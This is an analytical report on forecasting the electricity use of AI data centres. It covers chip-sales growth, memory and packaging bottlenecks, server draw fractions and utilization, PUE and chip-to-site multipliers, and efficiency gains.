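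By early 2026, Epoch AI had found that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, it estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also sees hints of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the company's accounts.

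One of the two rates measures growth in total computing power, and the other measures growth in quarterly sales. If sales in three successive years are 1, 2.5 and 6.25, the total goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75. It grows 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold, gradually approaching the 2.5-fold growth rate of sales. Growth in total computing power has slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 2.6-fold for the latest year. Computing power also grows faster than the number of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

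Growth of 2.5-fold a year is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast. Berkeley Lab's rated power per advanced chip barely changes after 2026, so 18% more chips a year means about 18% more rated power. If chips also do 30% more work per joule each year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.5-fold a year, so IDC is in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown.

Without a slowdown, the rated power of chips sold would grow about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.3), or nearly fourteenfold between 2026 and 2030. IDC's forecast implies a doubling over the same period. Little evidence supports either forecast for the last few of those years.

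### Extrapolating exponential growth

The best-known projection that assumes no slowdown comes from *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) by RAND, an American policy research organisation. It estimates that AI data centres could need an extra 10 GW of capacity in 2025, and a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The last two figures imply growth of 69% a year. As TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* pointed out, the projection holds only if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially.

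RAND's figure for 2025 was about right. The chips in Epoch's data had a combined rated power of about 5 GW at the end of 2024 and more than 10 GW by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch estimates that a data centre's total power is roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the chips added in 2025 would need about 10 GW or a little more.

The 2027 figure is also achievable. It would require total rated power to grow at most 1.8-fold a year from January 2026, slightly slower than recent chip sales suggest.

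RAND's 2030 forecast of 327 GW for AI alone is higher than Gartner's 290 GW for all data centres. An analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI found that over 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide was plausible by 2030, with over 50 GW of it in the United States. The 100 GW figure is closer to a floor than a central estimate, but RAND's forecast is about three times as high.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 to that annual growth and higher production a factor of 1.65. If power use scales with the amount of silicon, only the higher production adds much to electricity use. The world had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI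 compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Reaching 100 million on time would require growth of about 2.6-fold a year, which is the pace Epoch measured over the latest year.

### Memory, packaging and wafers

Factories may not be able to keep up with demand, because AI chips need three scarce inputs. The first is logic dies, which do the computing. A few factories cut these from silicon wafers, and most come from the Taiwanese company TSMC. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

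Epoch AI estimated that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones and laptops use the same logic wafers, so AI companies can get more of them by outbidding phone makers. Packaging and memory of these kinds already go almost entirely to AI, so their supply grows only when manufacturers build new production lines.

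Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck, partly because each chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200. All three big memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

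Epoch also expected logic wafers to become a more serious limit as new chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. By September 2026, 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC's chief executive had already called packaging extremely tight in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

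This complicates IDC's reasoning, which treats the supply of dies as the limit. If packaging is the limit instead, IDC's conclusion probably still holds, because bigger chips also take up more packaging area. But if makers have a fixed amount of memory and put twice as much on each chip, they can finish only half as many chips, and total rated power would fall unless each chip also drew twice as much power.

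Chip output can keep growing during a shortage. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025 (midpoints of Epoch's ranges). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market rumours of at least 200,000 a month in 2027, though the equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive. Capacity would then grow about 1.7-fold a year from the end of 2025, close to the 1.65-fold in *Compute Forecast*. If memory makers can match that growth, chip output will grow much faster until 2027 than the 18% a year in IDC's data, and the slowdown IDC expects would have to come later and be steeper.

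The supply of logic wafers could eventually limit growth in AI chips. If AI's use of these wafers grew by 69% a year, the rate RAND implies for the late 2020s, AI would need about 14 times as many in 2030 as in 2025. AI used 12% of the supply in 2025, so it would need over 1.6 times the world's entire 2025 output. Rising power per square millimetre of chip would reduce this to about 1.4 times, because each gigawatt would need fewer wafers. Reaching RAND's 327 GW would therefore require a large expansion of the most advanced factories, with AI using most of their output.

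### Could the world make enough chips for the American forecasts?

London Economics International, a consultancy, used chip supply to test the load forecasts of US grid operators and utilities. It did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group concerned that households would pay for power plants that nobody needed. The test has four steps:

1. Add up the published forecasts of data-centre demand, using the low case wherever there is one. The forecasts cover 77% of the US electricity system and rise from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of about 57 GW.
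2. Estimate the power that a data centre needs for each AI chip, including cooling and other equipment. This starts at about 1,500 watts in 2025 and rises to 1,750 watts in 2030.
3. Divide the yearly increases in demand by the power per chip. The answer is an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. Compare that with world production, which London Economics International estimated at 3.85 million chips in 2023, growing by 10.7% a year on average to 7.9 million in 2030.

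World production from 2025 to 2030 would then support 63 GW of new demand, and the United States would need 90% of it to match the load forecasts. London Economics International called that share unrealistic because the country accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand, and concluded that the forecasts were too high.

Several of London Economics International's choices favour the forecasts it was testing. It used the low cases, left out almost a quarter of the country, and treated every new chip as an addition, though some will replace old ones. Its starting point is also reasonable in gigawatts, although its chip count is odd. The 3.85 million leaves out custom chips, and Epoch counts only 1.3 million Nvidia AI chips for 2023, against London Economics International's 3.76 million. But the chip output it assumed for 2024 would need roughly 7 GW, as would the chips Epoch counts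 for that year.

The weak step in London Economics International's forecast is the growth rate, which it took from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, such as 11% growth in sales for 2025 and about 10% a year in contract chipmakers' revenue from 2026 to 2028. It used the higher forecasts and considered this generous. But AI chips are a small part of that industry and can grow much faster by taking wafers from other products. TSMC's packaging capacity, which limited AI chips more directly, nearly doubled during 2025. IDC expects 19 million accelerators a year for the American market by 2030, more than twice London Economics International's figure for the whole world.

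The assumed US share of new chips is also too low if Epoch's 72% is right. At 72%, 57 GW of US growth would require 79 GW of new chips worldwide, so chip production would have to grow about 18% a year after 2025, rather than the 8 to 10% that London Economics International assumed. Even the 90 GW of extra load that utilities expected by 2030 would require production to grow only about 36% a year, well below the recent pace.

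The chip-supply test therefore doesn't show that the American load forecasts are too high. BloombergNEF's chip-based scenario exceeds its base case, which likewise suggests that factories could supply more chips than American data centres will have the power to run. The load forecasts may still be too high, because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, as London Economics International also documented.

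## How much of their rated power do the chips draw?

On average, AI chips draw well below their rated power. The draw fraction, f in the hardware form, accounts for this. The companies with the largest fleets don't publish their power readings, so forecasters estimate f from tests on small numbers of servers and from what people in the industry tell them.

### Uptime, utilization, draw fraction and load factor

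A server with a rated power of 10 kW might be on for 99% of the hours in a year, do 30% of the computing it could have done, and draw 3.5 kW on average and 7 kW at its busiest. Its uptime is then 99%, its utilization is 30%, its draw fraction is 35% (3.5 ÷ 10) and its load factor, here average power divided by peak power, is 50% (3.5 ÷ 7). Estimating the server's electricity use from its rated power and uptime would give almost three times its actual use.

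Smith and colleagues use "utilization" to mean the average computing work a server does as a share of the most it could do. The term causes the most confusion because companies also use it for the share of their chips that customers have rented or that scheduling software has assigned to a job. When Google reported "100% utilization" for its eight-year-old TPUs, it probably meant that customers had booked all of them, since no chip computes at full speed for a whole year. Monitoring software reports the share of time in which a chip's computing units have work assigned, which can be high even while the units wait for data.

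### The average-power formula

In symbols, the calculation that Smith and colleagues use for a server's average power is:

average power = rated power × [αU + i(1 − U)]

The formula assumes that a server works for a fraction U of the year, called its utilization, and idles for the rest. The server draws a share α of its rated power when working and a share i when idle. A server that ran at half speed all year would therefore count the same as one that ran at full speed for half the year.

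The examples below set α to 1, which assumes that a working server draws its full rated power. The last column shows the draw divided by utilization, which would be 1 for a server that never idled.

| Server | U | i | Share of rated power drawn | Electricity per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Berkeley Lab's central case for 2030 | 20% | 20% | 36% | 1.80 |
| Inference, Berkeley Lab's High Inference Energy scenario | 30% | 30% | 51% | 1.70 |
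| Training | 80% | 20% | 84% | 1.05 |

The training server draws 2.3 times as much power as the inference server in the first row, but it does four times as much work, so it uses 42% less electricity per computation. Assuming busier chips therefore raises a forecast based on a fixed number of chips but lowers one based on a fixed amount of computing.

The real α is well below 1. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets it at 70% for AI servers, with a range of 60 to 80% for later years, and the 2026 edition doesn't revise it. With α at 70%, the three servers in the table draw 30%, 42% and 60% of their rated power.

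To get one figure for all AI servers, Smith and colleagues average the utilization of training and inference, weighted by each one's share of AI servers' power. Using information from Omdia, they put training's share at about 35% in 2024 and roughly 20% in 2030. The average draw fraction falls from about 40% in 2024 to 36% in 2030 because a growing share of the servers do inference and are idle most of the time. In the High Inference Energy scenario, the fraction is 46%, which matches the 28% increase in average power that they report. That increase adds 21% to their total for all data centres.

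The 36% average may be slightly too high. It uses Omdia's 20% as training's share of rated capacity. If that figure is instead a share of the electricity that servers actually draw, training would account for only about 11% of rated capacity, because training servers draw twice as much per rated kilowatt. The average would then be 33%.

### Measurements on H100 servers

Much of the evidence for α comes from a single machine. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight Nvidia H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW. They used it to train ResNet, an image classifier, with small and large batches (sets of images processed together), and then a version of the language model Llama 2. They also ran a stress test that pushed the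 GPUs, CPUs and memory to their limits at the same time.

| Work | Median power | Share of rated power | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1.86 kW | 18% | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 images | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 images | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% |
| Stress test | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% |

Even the stress test left 17% of the rated power unused. A server's rated power is the sum of its components' maximum power, and the components almost never reach their maximums at the same moment. The readings also give a rough check on the formula. With the idle and stress-test readings as its end points, it predicts 4.2, 6.9 and 8.0 kW for the three training runs, within about 10% of the measured power.

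In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) added public benchmark results from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company whose servers had the same eight GPUs and power rating. The combined data cover nine training runs on 1, 8 or 64 servers. Average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kW, or 45 to 76% of the rating, and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW (86%). Training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 64 servers took 7.67 kW per server, almost as much as Llama 2 on one server. Another 64-server run averaged only 5.91 kW, but it lasted about two minutes.

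The unweighted average of the nine runs is 65% of rated power. Shehabi and colleagues used an earlier analysis of the same kind of data and put the average at 74%, then lowered it to 70% because some commercial work doesn't keep the chips fully busy. The 70% figure is reasonable for H100s, but most of the servers in a 2030 forecast will have later chips. The largest of the nine runs also used only 512 GPUs, while companies train their largest models on tens of thousands.

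Berkeley Lab may also be counting some pauses twice. During training, chips regularly stop to wait for results from other chips, so the average power of a run, which sets α, already includes those waits. In the 2024 report, the 80% for training was the share of time that servers spent on training runs, but in the 2026 report it is an average that also allows for time spent on communication between chips. If both numbers include the pauses, the estimate is too low. Using the stress-test figure of 83% for α would raise a training server's estimated draw from 60% to 70% of its rated power.

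Ratings also overstate peak power draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a 1 MW data centre that served a language model to users. In every scenario except the one with 20% average utilization, all the servers were busy at some point during the year. Yet the site never drew more than 80% of its rated power, because individual servers rarely reached their maximum. Latif and colleagues calculated that racks designed for five H100 servers could hold a sixth server and still keep their planned safety margin.

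A planner at a Virginia utility, talking to Newkirk and colleagues about sites that claim 100 MW of rated IT load, asked "how much demand is that really?" Under Berkeley Lab's assumptions, the servers at such a site would draw about 60 MW on average if they only did training and 30 MW if they only did inference. The peak might be around 80 MW in either case.

### Idle power

At 20% utilization, an inference server's draw fraction is 30%, and idling accounts for 16 of those 30 percentage points. The idle share, i, therefore matters more for inference than α does.

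Smith and colleagues set i at 20%, based on the 18% reading at Brookhaven. Industry experts told them that i could reach 50% at commercial sites, because operators may change the power-management settings to make servers respond faster. An architect at a large chip maker supported the 20% figure but didn't confirm that it would hold once customers ran the hardware. The High Inference Energy scenario goes up to 30%. If i were 50%, an inference server would draw 54% of its rated power, so it would use 80% more electricity than in the central case.

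A server waiting for requests draws more power than an empty one partly because its GPUs have a model loaded. According to *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), an H100 draws about 72 watts with nothing loaded and about 125 watts with a model loaded, or 10% and 18% of its 700-watt rating. If the Brookhaven server was idling without a model, loading one on all eight GPUs would have added about 0.4 kW and raised its idle draw from 18% to 22% of its rated power.

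*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap on Nvidia's L40S, a smaller chip rated at 350 watts. The chip drew around 110 watts (31%) while a program was loaded but idle, and 35 watts (10%) after the program ended. It keeps its clock speed high while it waits so that it can resume work quickly. In a controlled test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of waiting.

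These readings make 20 to 30% plausible and give little support to 50%. But they cover only the GPUs, and operators may also keep the surrounding processors, memory and fans running at a high level.

### How busy are the servers?

The evidence on utilization is weaker still. After conversations with industry experts, the 2024 Berkeley Lab report assumed 80% for training and 40% for inference, with a range of 37.5 to 42.5% for inference. Two years later, after further advice from the industry, Smith and colleagues cut the inference figure to 20% by 2030, far below that range. Lacking measurements of inference fleets, they used the figures for ordinary servers in company data centres, because several experts had said inference servers were probably about as busy.

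Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has since released the most detailed public data on a commercial fleet. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work run on 155,410 GPUs. About 55% of the work was online inference, which answers live requests; 22% was offline inference, which runs in batches with no user waiting; and 20% was training. GPUs doing online inference had a median utilization of 6%, measured as the share of time their computing units were active.

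GPUs at 6% utilization can draw much more than 6% of their rated power. Alibaba released no power readings, but *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), a separate study at Louisiana State University, estimated the fleet's power from the records. It assumed, based on other measurements, that GPUs doing online inference draw at least 43% of their rated power. A chip writing text spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which takes a lot of power while the computing units look almost inactive. The Berkeley Lab formula, which assumes that power rises in a straight line from idle to full, would give 23% at 6% utilization. The two figures are based on different definitions of utilization, but the gap suggests that the straight-line estimate may be too low for chatbots.

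By this estimate, the Alibaba fleet drew 56 MW on average, including cooling, with an uncertainty range of 46 to 69 MW. Its power varied by only about 6% within a day. The load factor (average power divided by power in the highest hour) was 82%, and it would have been higher if the fleet's power hadn't grown by 39% over the period.

Alibaba's fleet is an imperfect guide to those of American AI companies. Older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products, accounted for about 70% of its online-inference hours, and the data exclude training of the largest models.

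University clusters provide actual power readings, though from smaller and more varied fleets. Lei and colleagues recorded the power of 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. The GPUs used 41.6% of the electricity they would have used at constant rated power, close to Berkeley Lab's 36 to 40% for AI servers. The agreement could be a coincidence, since only 24 of the GPUs were H100s and only 8 were the later B200s. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 319 GPUs at another university, found that half of all jobs averaged less than 5% utilization, but this counts a student's brief test the same as a week of training. In the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, jobs of two hours or more used 91% of the electricity that went to jobs.

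### Why inference fleets have spare capacity

People send most of their requests at certain hours and expect an answer within seconds, so a company needs enough servers for the busiest moment. At Alibaba, the departments that run online services reserve GPUs for daytime traffic, special events and backup in case other machines fail. Many of those GPUs are idle at night.

Suppose a chatbot needs 100 servers at its busiest hour and 50 on average. The company keeps another 25 in reserve and, to keep replies fast, never runs a server above half its maximum computing rate. Average utilization is then (50 ÷ 125) × 0.5 = 20%, which is Berkeley Lab's figure for 2030, even though the company considers every server necessary.

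Operators can do more with the same servers by batching, or handling many requests at once. To write each word, or part of a word, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory. With one user, the computing units mostly wait for that reading, but with thirty users, the same reading serves them all. Each user may wait longer, though. The ResNet tests at Brookhaven show how much electricity larger batches can save, although they involved training. Larger batches raised power draw by a third but cut the time for the same number of passes through the data to a fifth, so the training used a quarter of the electricity.

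Scheduling can also keep chips busy when demand is low. Alibaba lets lower-priority jobs, such as offline inference, run on spare GPUs and interrupts them when live services need the capacity. This raised the share of GPUs assigned to a job from 68% to 93%. The opposite approach is to concentrate work on fewer GPUs and run the rest at low clock speeds. When Lei and colleagues tested this by replaying coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud on eight GPUs, electricity use fell by 44%, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 80% longer.

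Filling idle time and concentrating requests on fewer chips move a forecast in opposite directions. If operators filled idle time until inference servers reached 40% utilization, each server would draw 40% of its rated power instead of 30%, using a third more electricity to do twice the work. Concentrating requests on fewer chips would save electricity if operators left the other chips idle. While chips are scarce and expensive, most operators will probably prefer to fill them.

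Utilization also depends on what people ask for. When Lei and colleagues replayed records of real requests, the GPUs spent 76% of their time waiting between requests if those were short coding requests, but only 18% if they needed long chains of reasoning. If AI companies keep moving toward long-running tasks, 20% may be too low for 2030, which would make Berkeley Lab's central forecast too low for the same number of chips.

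## How much electricity goes to servers, networks and cooling around the chips?

Accelerators use more power than anything else in an AI data centre, but in December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they took about 40% of the total at a site running at full power. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, network equipment, cooling and electrical losses. Forecasters who start from chips have to add power for all of this, and they add quite different amounts.

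### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and the power usually passes through uninterruptible power supplies, whose batteries keep the servers running in an outage until backup generators start. Every conversion turns some of the electricity into heat. Inside the racks, power-supply units produce the low-voltage direct current that the accelerators, processors, memory and fans need.

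Almost all of the electricity the equipment uses ends up as heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. In new AI sites, a liquid flows through metal plates in the servers and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Older sites mostly blow cooled air through the racks, which gets harder as servers use more power in the same space. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025.

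The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* attributes about 60% of electricity use in data centres of all kinds to servers, 5% to storage and up to 5% to network equipment. Cooling uses about 7% in efficient hyperscale centres and over 30% in less efficient centres that companies run for themselves.

Epoch AI's breakdown of power use in AI data centres starts from the rated power of the GPUs and adds one layer at a time. It uses Nvidia's specifications for the 72-GPU GB200 NVL72 rack and Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of these racks.

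| Layer | Power added per watt of GPU | Running total | Share of site's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 41% |
| Processors, memory and other parts of the same servers | 0.53 | 1.53 | 22% |
| Switches and other IT equipment outside the servers | 0.21 | 1.74 | 9% |
| Cooling, conversion losses and lighting | 0.70 | 2.44 | 29% |

The 9% for equipment outside the servers is easy to miss because P in the hardware form covers only the server. A forecaster has to add this equipment separately. Adding 14%, as Epoch does, would raise forecast A from 95 to 108 TWh. Smith and colleagues model storage and networks separately, using methods from their 2024 report, and get shares very similar to Omdia's. Wu and Brocklehurst (2025), in *Total Energy Model 4.0*, add a fixed percentage of server energy and say that better data would improve the estimate. The error is probably small with either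 method, because this equipment uses only about a tenth of the total.

### How low is PUE?

PUE, total electricity use divided by IT use, covers only the last row of the table. Smith and colleagues use simulations of cooling systems to estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, falling to 1.136 in 2030. Their average for all US data centres falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 as the shift towards efficient sites continues.

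Averages from industry surveys are higher. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a world average of 1.52, based on 644 answers from data-centre operators. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 but has barely moved since, because operators had already made the cheap improvements, such as keeping hot and cold air apart. New sites often reach 1.3 or better, but old ones stay open. More than a quarter of the respondents work in data centres over 15 years old.

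The survey average counts every site equally, regardless of size. Suppose nine 1 MW server rooms have a PUE of 1.6 and one 100 MW site has a PUE of 1.2. The simple average is 1.56, but the ten sites together use only 1.23 times as much electricity as their IT equipment. When the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, weighted its survey by size, the average fell from 1.52 to 1.36 (*The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers*, 2026). The weighted figure is the right one for forecasting electricity use. Even that may be too low for the whole industry, because efficient sites may be more likely to report their PUE, as Wu and Brocklehurst warn.

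Smith and colleagues' two averages for 2030 are hard to reconcile. In their central case, AI servers use 55% of all data-centre electricity, or about 357 TWh. If they all had a PUE of 1.136, they would need about 406 TWh with cooling and losses included. That would leave 243 TWh for the other IT equipment, which itself uses 120 TWh. Its PUE would then be about 2.0, worse than the world average Uptime found in 2011. The model probably includes many AI servers in ordinary data centres, so 1.136 describes only the specialised sites. If the other equipment had a PUE of 1.5, AI servers would average about 1.3.

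A low PUE also doesn't guarantee low electricity use. Server fans count as IT equipment. Suppose a site uses 100 MW for IT, including 5 MW for server fans, and 20 MW for everything else. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and the other 20 MW stays the same, the site's total falls from 120 to 115 MW, but its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.21. Operators can also lower PUE by evaporating water on site instead of running chillers. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud business funded, finds that companies that design their own buildings and choose their own servers tend to do best on both water and PUE.

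### Annual PUE and peak PUE

PUE is normally calculated over a whole year, but a site's grid connection must supply enough power for the hottest afternoon. Epoch AI therefore uses a "peak PUE", a site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Its *Methodology* sets this at 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless there is evidence about the particular site. The 96 AI data centres Epoch AI tracks have 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of total capacity, a ratio of 1.3.

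The evidence for these peak values is thin. Epoch's 1.4 is the average of 1.35, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and 1.44, from Uptime's data on sites of at least 30 MW. But Uptime asks operators for their annual average, and Epoch expects the peak to be slightly higher. The hyperscaler value of 1.2 allows a margin above Google's annual average of 1.09.

Confusing peak and annual PUE causes errors of 10 to 15%. A site with 100 MW of IT equipment, a peak PUE of 1.3 and an annual PUE of 1.15 needs 130 MW of capacity, but a planner who used the annual PUE would provide only 115 MW. If the equipment draws an average of 60 MW, the site draws 69 MW and uses 0.60 TWh in a year. Using the peak PUE would give 0.68 TWh.

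### From chip ratings to 30 GW

In January 2026, Epoch AI used its multiplier to estimate the power capacity that all the world's AI chips would need. It multiplied the number of chips of each type sold since 2022 by that type's rated power, for a total of just under 12 GW. It then multiplied this total by 2.5, rounded from the 2.44 in the table, to get about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

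Epoch's estimate assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at full power at once. Epoch also applies a ratio from one Nvidia system to every chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, whose servers may need more or less supporting equipment.

Some journalists have reported the figure as actual use. Business Today (2026), reporting on a Stanford study, wrote that AI data centres "were using" 29.6 GW in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8 GW. These are almost certainly Epoch's capacity figures, since their ratio is 2.5 and the article makes the same comparison with New York. A constant draw of 30 GW would add up to 263 TWh a year, more than half of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for all the world's data centres in 2025.

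Estimates of actual use are much lower. *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster* (Bizo, 2025), an Uptime analysis from May 2025, projected that generative AI would draw 5 GW of IT power by the end of the year, or 6.5 GW with its assumed PUE of 1.3. Its figure of 38 TWh a year matches an average IT load of only 3.3 GW, so that figure probably covers 2025 as a whole, while the load was still growing. The projection is probably low, because it uses Nvidia's shipments and leaves out other kinds of AI. Applying Berkeley Lab's draw fraction of about 40% and PUE of 1.145 to the chips Epoch counted, along with their servers and networks, gives roughly 9 GW.

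Epoch's other publications imply smaller multipliers. With the hyperscaler PUE of 1.2, the same calculation gives 2.09, and the world total falls to about 25 GW. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the method for its database of GPU clusters, multiplies chip power by 1.82 and then by a PUE of about 1.14, for a total of 2.07. The 1.82 is the ratio of server power to chip power for Nvidia's H100 server (10.2 kW for eight 700-watt chips), so it leaves out switches between servers. The Epoch AI page on chip sales gives only a rough doubling of chip power. With that doubling, RAND's forecast of 10 GW of extra AI capacity in 2025 looks about right, but a multiplier of 2.5 would raise the need to about 12.5 GW and make the forecast somewhat low.

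### Measured energy gives a smaller multiplier

All of these multipliers apply to rated power. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* instead reports the electricity that Google's servers used, measured at their power supplies. For a typical text request to the Gemini apps in May 2025, active accelerators used 58% of the electricity, processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%. The total was 1.72 times what the active accelerators used.

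Ritchie similarly writes in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, a summary of an IEA report, that GPUs can use 50 to 60% of a hyperscale centre's energy, which implies that the whole centre uses 1.7 to 2.0 times as much energy as its GPUs. Epoch's GPU share of 40% is lower mainly because it describes peak capacity and uses a PUE of 1.4. Google's overhead was much smaller, and its researchers left out the data-centre network because they judged its share of a text request's energy negligible.

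Google's ratio of 1.72 includes idle machines, which the draw fraction in the hardware form already covers, so using it there would count them twice. Without idle machines, the ratio is about 1.56 (1.43 to include the rest of the server, times a PUE of 1.09). Both ratios are based on one company's text requests and may not apply to training, where thousands of servers exchange data constantly.

### Counting the same power twice

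The most serious errors come from applying a multiplier to the wrong kind of power, because power figures for the same chips differ widely depending on what they include. The chips that Epoch counted have a combined rated power of 11.8 GW. By the ratios in the first table, their servers are rated at 18.1 GW, all the IT equipment comes to 20.6 GW, and the sites need 28.8 GW.

| Calculation | Result | Error | What went wrong |
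|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power × 1.4 | 16.5 GW | −43% | Leaves out the rest of the server and the network |
| Server power × 1.4 | 25.3 GW | −12% | Leaves out the network |
| Chip power × 2.44 | 28.8 GW | – | – |
| Site power × 1.4 | 40.3 GW | +40% | Counts cooling twice |
| Server power × 2.44 | 44.1 GW | +53% | Counts processors and memory twice |
| IT power × 2.44 | 50.3 GW | +74% | Counts the server and the network twice |

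The highest result is three times the lowest. These mistakes are easy to make because companies and journalists often give a figure in kilowatts per "GPU" without specifying what it includes. For an H100, the figure could be 700 watts for the chip, 1,275 watts for its share of the server, or about 1,700 watts for the site capacity it might need.

### How much can this factor vary?

PUE can't explain much of the disagreement about AI's electricity use. It can't fall below 1, so even a building with no cooling and no losses would use only 12% less electricity than one at Berkeley Lab's 1.136. At Bizo's 1.3, a building with the same IT equipment would use 14% more. Smith and colleagues varied PUE in their 2024 report but not in the 2026 edition, because they consider their data reliable and had no feedback suggesting a change. PUE would matter more if many AI servers end up in ordinary data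 centres, but it would still change AI's total by less than Smith and colleagues' test of inference servers, which raises AI servers' average power by 28%.

The multiplier from chips to sites varies more, from 1.72 for Google's measured energy to 2.5 for Epoch's capacity estimate, a difference of 45%. Much of that gap comes from comparing a multiplier for energy, in terawatt-hours, with one for capacity, in gigawatts. Capacity multipliers alone range from about 2.1 to 2.5, a difference of roughly 20%. Smith and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting from the rated power of whole servers, which for Nvidia's systems comes from published specifications. Forecasts that start from chip sales, as Epoch's do, need an extra step to get from chips to servers.

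## Will more efficient chips and models reduce total electricity use?

More efficient chips and models probably won't reduce AI's total electricity use before 2030. AI companies need far less electricity for a given task than they did a year ago, but their customers want so much more work that total use keeps rising. Forecasts built from chip sales can't show these opposing effects, because efficiency cancels out of their calculations. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on how to measure AI's use of resources, that such forecasts assume utilization and efficiency at too general a level for anyone to work out what a better model would save.

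Usage-based forecasts start from demand instead:

annual electricity use = tasks per year × electricity per task

A forecast can multiply the number of AI tasks by the electricity each one uses. For example, a chatbot that answers 1 billion questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) each uses 0.11 TWh a year. The forecaster has to guess how fast electricity use per task will fall and what people will be asking AI to do by 2030.

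### Chips and software

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, so each computation needs about 29% less electricity each year. The IEA gives 30 to 40% a year for leading chips over the past decade and thinks the gains are slowing because manufacturers are finding it harder to shrink transistors. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and a 40% improvement multiplies it by 5.4. A forecaster who assumed the lower rate could therefore predict 45% more electricity use in 2030 than one who assumed the higher rate, even if both expected the same amount of computing.

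Software efficiency depends on how many computations a task needs. Developers have built small models that match older, larger ones. They also store numbers at lower precision, reuse earlier computations, and group requests into bigger batches. Companies can make these changes on chips they already own, whereas hardware gains require buying new equipment. According to research cited by the IEA, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The research measured training, so it is only a rough guide to efficiency gains in running finished models.

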